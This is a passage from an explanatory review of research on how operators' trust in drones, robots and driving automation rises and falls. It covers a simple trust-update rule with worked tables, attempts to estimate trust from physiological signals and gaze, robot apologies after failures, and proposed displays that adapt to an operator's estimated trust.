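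The groups did differ on two individual questions. Operators with the more accurate system were more likely to agree that it analysed problems consistently, and that they would believe it over themselves when uncertain. The difference in trust was largest among the most tired operators. These results deserve less weight than the questionnaires, because Wilson and colleagues had only a handful of people at each level of fatigue. They recorded how operators used the system but did not report whether use differed between the groups.

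### A simple rule for updating trust

Many of these patterns fit a rule in which trust moves part of the way towards each new experience:

new trust = old trust + a × (experience − old trust)

Trust and experience are both scored from 0 to 100, and *a* is the share of the gap between them that the person's trust closes after each experience. If *a* is 0.2, a perfect flight, scored 100, raises an operator's trust from 60 to 68.

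People may react more strongly to bad experiences than to good ones, which the rule can represent with a different value of a for each. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) fitted a similar model to data from 51 people supervising an autonomous robotic system. It classed 59% of them as responding about equally to good and bad performance, 33% as pessimistic and 8% as optimistic.

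The next table shows how the three types would respond to the same seven flights. All three use a value of 0.2 for a good flight. For a bad flight, which is scored 0, the even responder uses 0.2, the pessimist 0.5 and the optimist 0.1. These values are invented.

| Flight | Even | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Good | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| Good | 74 | 74 | 74 |
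| Bad | 60 | 37 | 67 |
| Good | 68 | 50 | 74 |
| Good | 74 | 60 | 79 |
| Good | 79 | 68 | 83 |
| Good | 83 | 74 | 86 |

The even responder recovers after two good flights and the pessimist after four. The rule also predicts where trust settles in the long run. If p is the share of good flights, and u and d are the values of a for good and bad ones, trust T stops changing on average when gains and losses balance:

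u × p × (100 − T) = d × (1 − p) × T

For a drone that succeeds on 90% of its flights, the even responder's trust settles around 90, the pessimist's around 78 and the optimist's around 95. Under this rule, watching more flights never corrects the pessimist's distrust. They would need other information, such as the drone's success rate.

Because the experience score is the operator's own judgement, a correct act can reduce trust. If the even responder has trust of 74 and scores an unexplained turn to the south at 30, their trust falls to 65. If the display shows the second storm and they score the same turn at 90, their trust rises to 77. A nuisance activation of Auto GCAS can lower trust in the same way, even though the aircraft was never in danger.

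The rule also casts doubt on one of Scielzo and Lin's conclusions. They argue that the accuracy of the first few recommendations anchors trust for the whole mission. But they compared averages over whole missions, and an early failure lowers more of the ratings in an average than a late one does. Take an even responder who starts at 60:

| Order of recommendations | Average trust | Trust at the end |
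|---|---|---|
| Three right, then two wrong | 67 | 51 |
| Three wrong, then two right | 43 | 56 |

This person ends up trusting the system slightly more after the bad start, although the averages suggest that a good start matters most. The first order also has more correct recommendations. To show anchoring, the researchers would have to give people the same numbers of right and wrong recommendations in different orders and compare their final ratings.

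### Estimating trust without asking

Busy operators cannot keep stopping to rate their trust in a system, so researchers try to estimate it from behaviour and bodily signals. Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, recorded 12 people as they worked with a simulated system that searched satellite data for troop movements. Participants could accept each result or open the images before agreeing or disagreeing. Each attended four test sessions on different days. The system was right 84% of the time in some sessions and 67% in others, and its messages were either terse or natural.

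The researchers measured heart activity, breathing, skin conductance, brain activity, eye movements and button clicks, and collected personality and background questionnaires. They used these data to build a linear formula that predicted people's trust ratings. The formula accounted for about 64% of the variation in ratings on trials not used to build it.

This is stronger evidence than Trujillo's similar figure, which came from the runs she used to fit her formula. But Rindfuss and colleagues have not yet tested their formula on new people. With only 12 participants, the formula's accuracy could come partly from background questionnaire answers that indicate who tends to give high ratings. An operator would also have to wear a cap of brain sensors, a chest band, finger electrodes and eye-tracking glasses.

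Scielzo and Lin used a simpler sensor, a wristband, but the simulator's metal shell blocked much of its signal. They found a statistically significant change in heart rate around the reports that told pilots whether they had been right, but it was only about 0.07 standard deviations, too small to reveal much about an operator's trust at any one moment. They also cite a preliminary model by Gibbs and colleagues that classified trust from gaze.

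A camera can record gaze without touching the operator, but gaze may not measure the same thing as other signs of trust. Tang, Lu and You (2026), in *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust*, tested 30 young men in a driving simulator with partial and full automation. They calculated how much each man's monitoring, hazard detection and braking time differed between the two modes. The three differences were almost unrelated to each other, with correlations no stronger than 0.14, and none was reliably related to trust ratings from before the drive.

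Tang and colleagues conclude that these measures reflect separate parts of how people adjust to automation. Some of the result could be noise, because each man faced only five real hazards with each type of automation. Still, a system that estimated trust from gaze alone could wrongly classify a driver who watches the instruments as ready to brake.

### Apologies and explanations

If trust falls too far after a failure, the vehicle or its makers might try to restore that trust. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), 30 people worked with a robot that first delivered materials successfully and then was made to fail. Average trust was 76.5 out of 100 after the success and 57.0 after the failure. The robot then showed a sad face and apologised, and trust rose to 65.6, recovering 44% of the loss. After a failure in a second task, trust dropped from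 74.2 to 54.1, then rose to 61.0.

The averages include all 30 people, so they can't be compared with a group that received no apology. Ebinger's drivers recovered their trust completely without an apology, and some of the recovery with the robot may also have come from time passing. In the evacuation experiment that Lyons and colleagues describe, an apology worked only if it came just before people had to decide whether to follow the robot.

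An explanation that identifies the cause of a failure can help people predict the next one, while an apology neither does this nor improves the machine. Suppose the delivery drone strayed because ice had blocked its airspeed sensor. An operator who learns this has reason to trust the drone less in freezing cloud and about as much as before on a warm day. If the drone only apologises, the operator may trust it more in both conditions.

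### Displays that respond to estimated trust

Scielzo and Lin propose displays that respond to distrust or overtrust by changing how much information they show. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* describes plans for an autonomous system that adjusts its own behaviour to guide the supervisor's trust to an appropriate level. Trujillo had a similar aim in 2016. None of these studies tested such a system.

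A system of this kind would have to repeat four steps:

1. Estimate the operator's trust.
2. Estimate how much trust the vehicle deserves at that moment.
3. Compare the two.
4. Change the display in a way that should close the gap.

The second estimate is the weakest part because it comes from the vehicle's assessment of itself. In the earlier example, a drone whose model omitted a 2 m/s headwind estimated an 83% chance of arriving on time, when the real chance was 25%. If an operator saw the drone falling behind and their trust dropped to 40, the system would calculate that they trusted the drone 43 points too little and try to reassure them. They would actually be trusting it 15 points too much, and their suspicion might be the only sign that the model was wrong.

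Errors in estimating trust would add to this. If operators' ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, a formula as accurate as Rindfuss's would typically be off by about 12 points. A system that reacted to a 10-point gap would often be correcting an error in its own estimate.

A simpler alternative, if the drone has a good estimate of its chance of success, is to show that number to the operator, which requires no estimate of their trust. The case for adapting the display to the operator's trust is that people may not notice the number or may use it badly, as the students did with the Recommender's confidence labels. An operator who has stopped looking at a struggling drone might benefit from an alert that a more attentive operator would find annoying. In that case, the system could respond to where the operator is looking, which is easier to measure than trust.

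The display could draw attention to the headwind or show the drone's record in similar weather, giving the operator evidence to revise their trust in either direction. A friendlier voice or hidden warnings would only push trust up. Wilson and colleagues caution that raising trust should not be the goal if it leads operators to rely on a system when they should not. A display that learns from trust ratings alone would learn to raise trust. Designers could have it learn from operators' hit rate and correct rejection rate instead.
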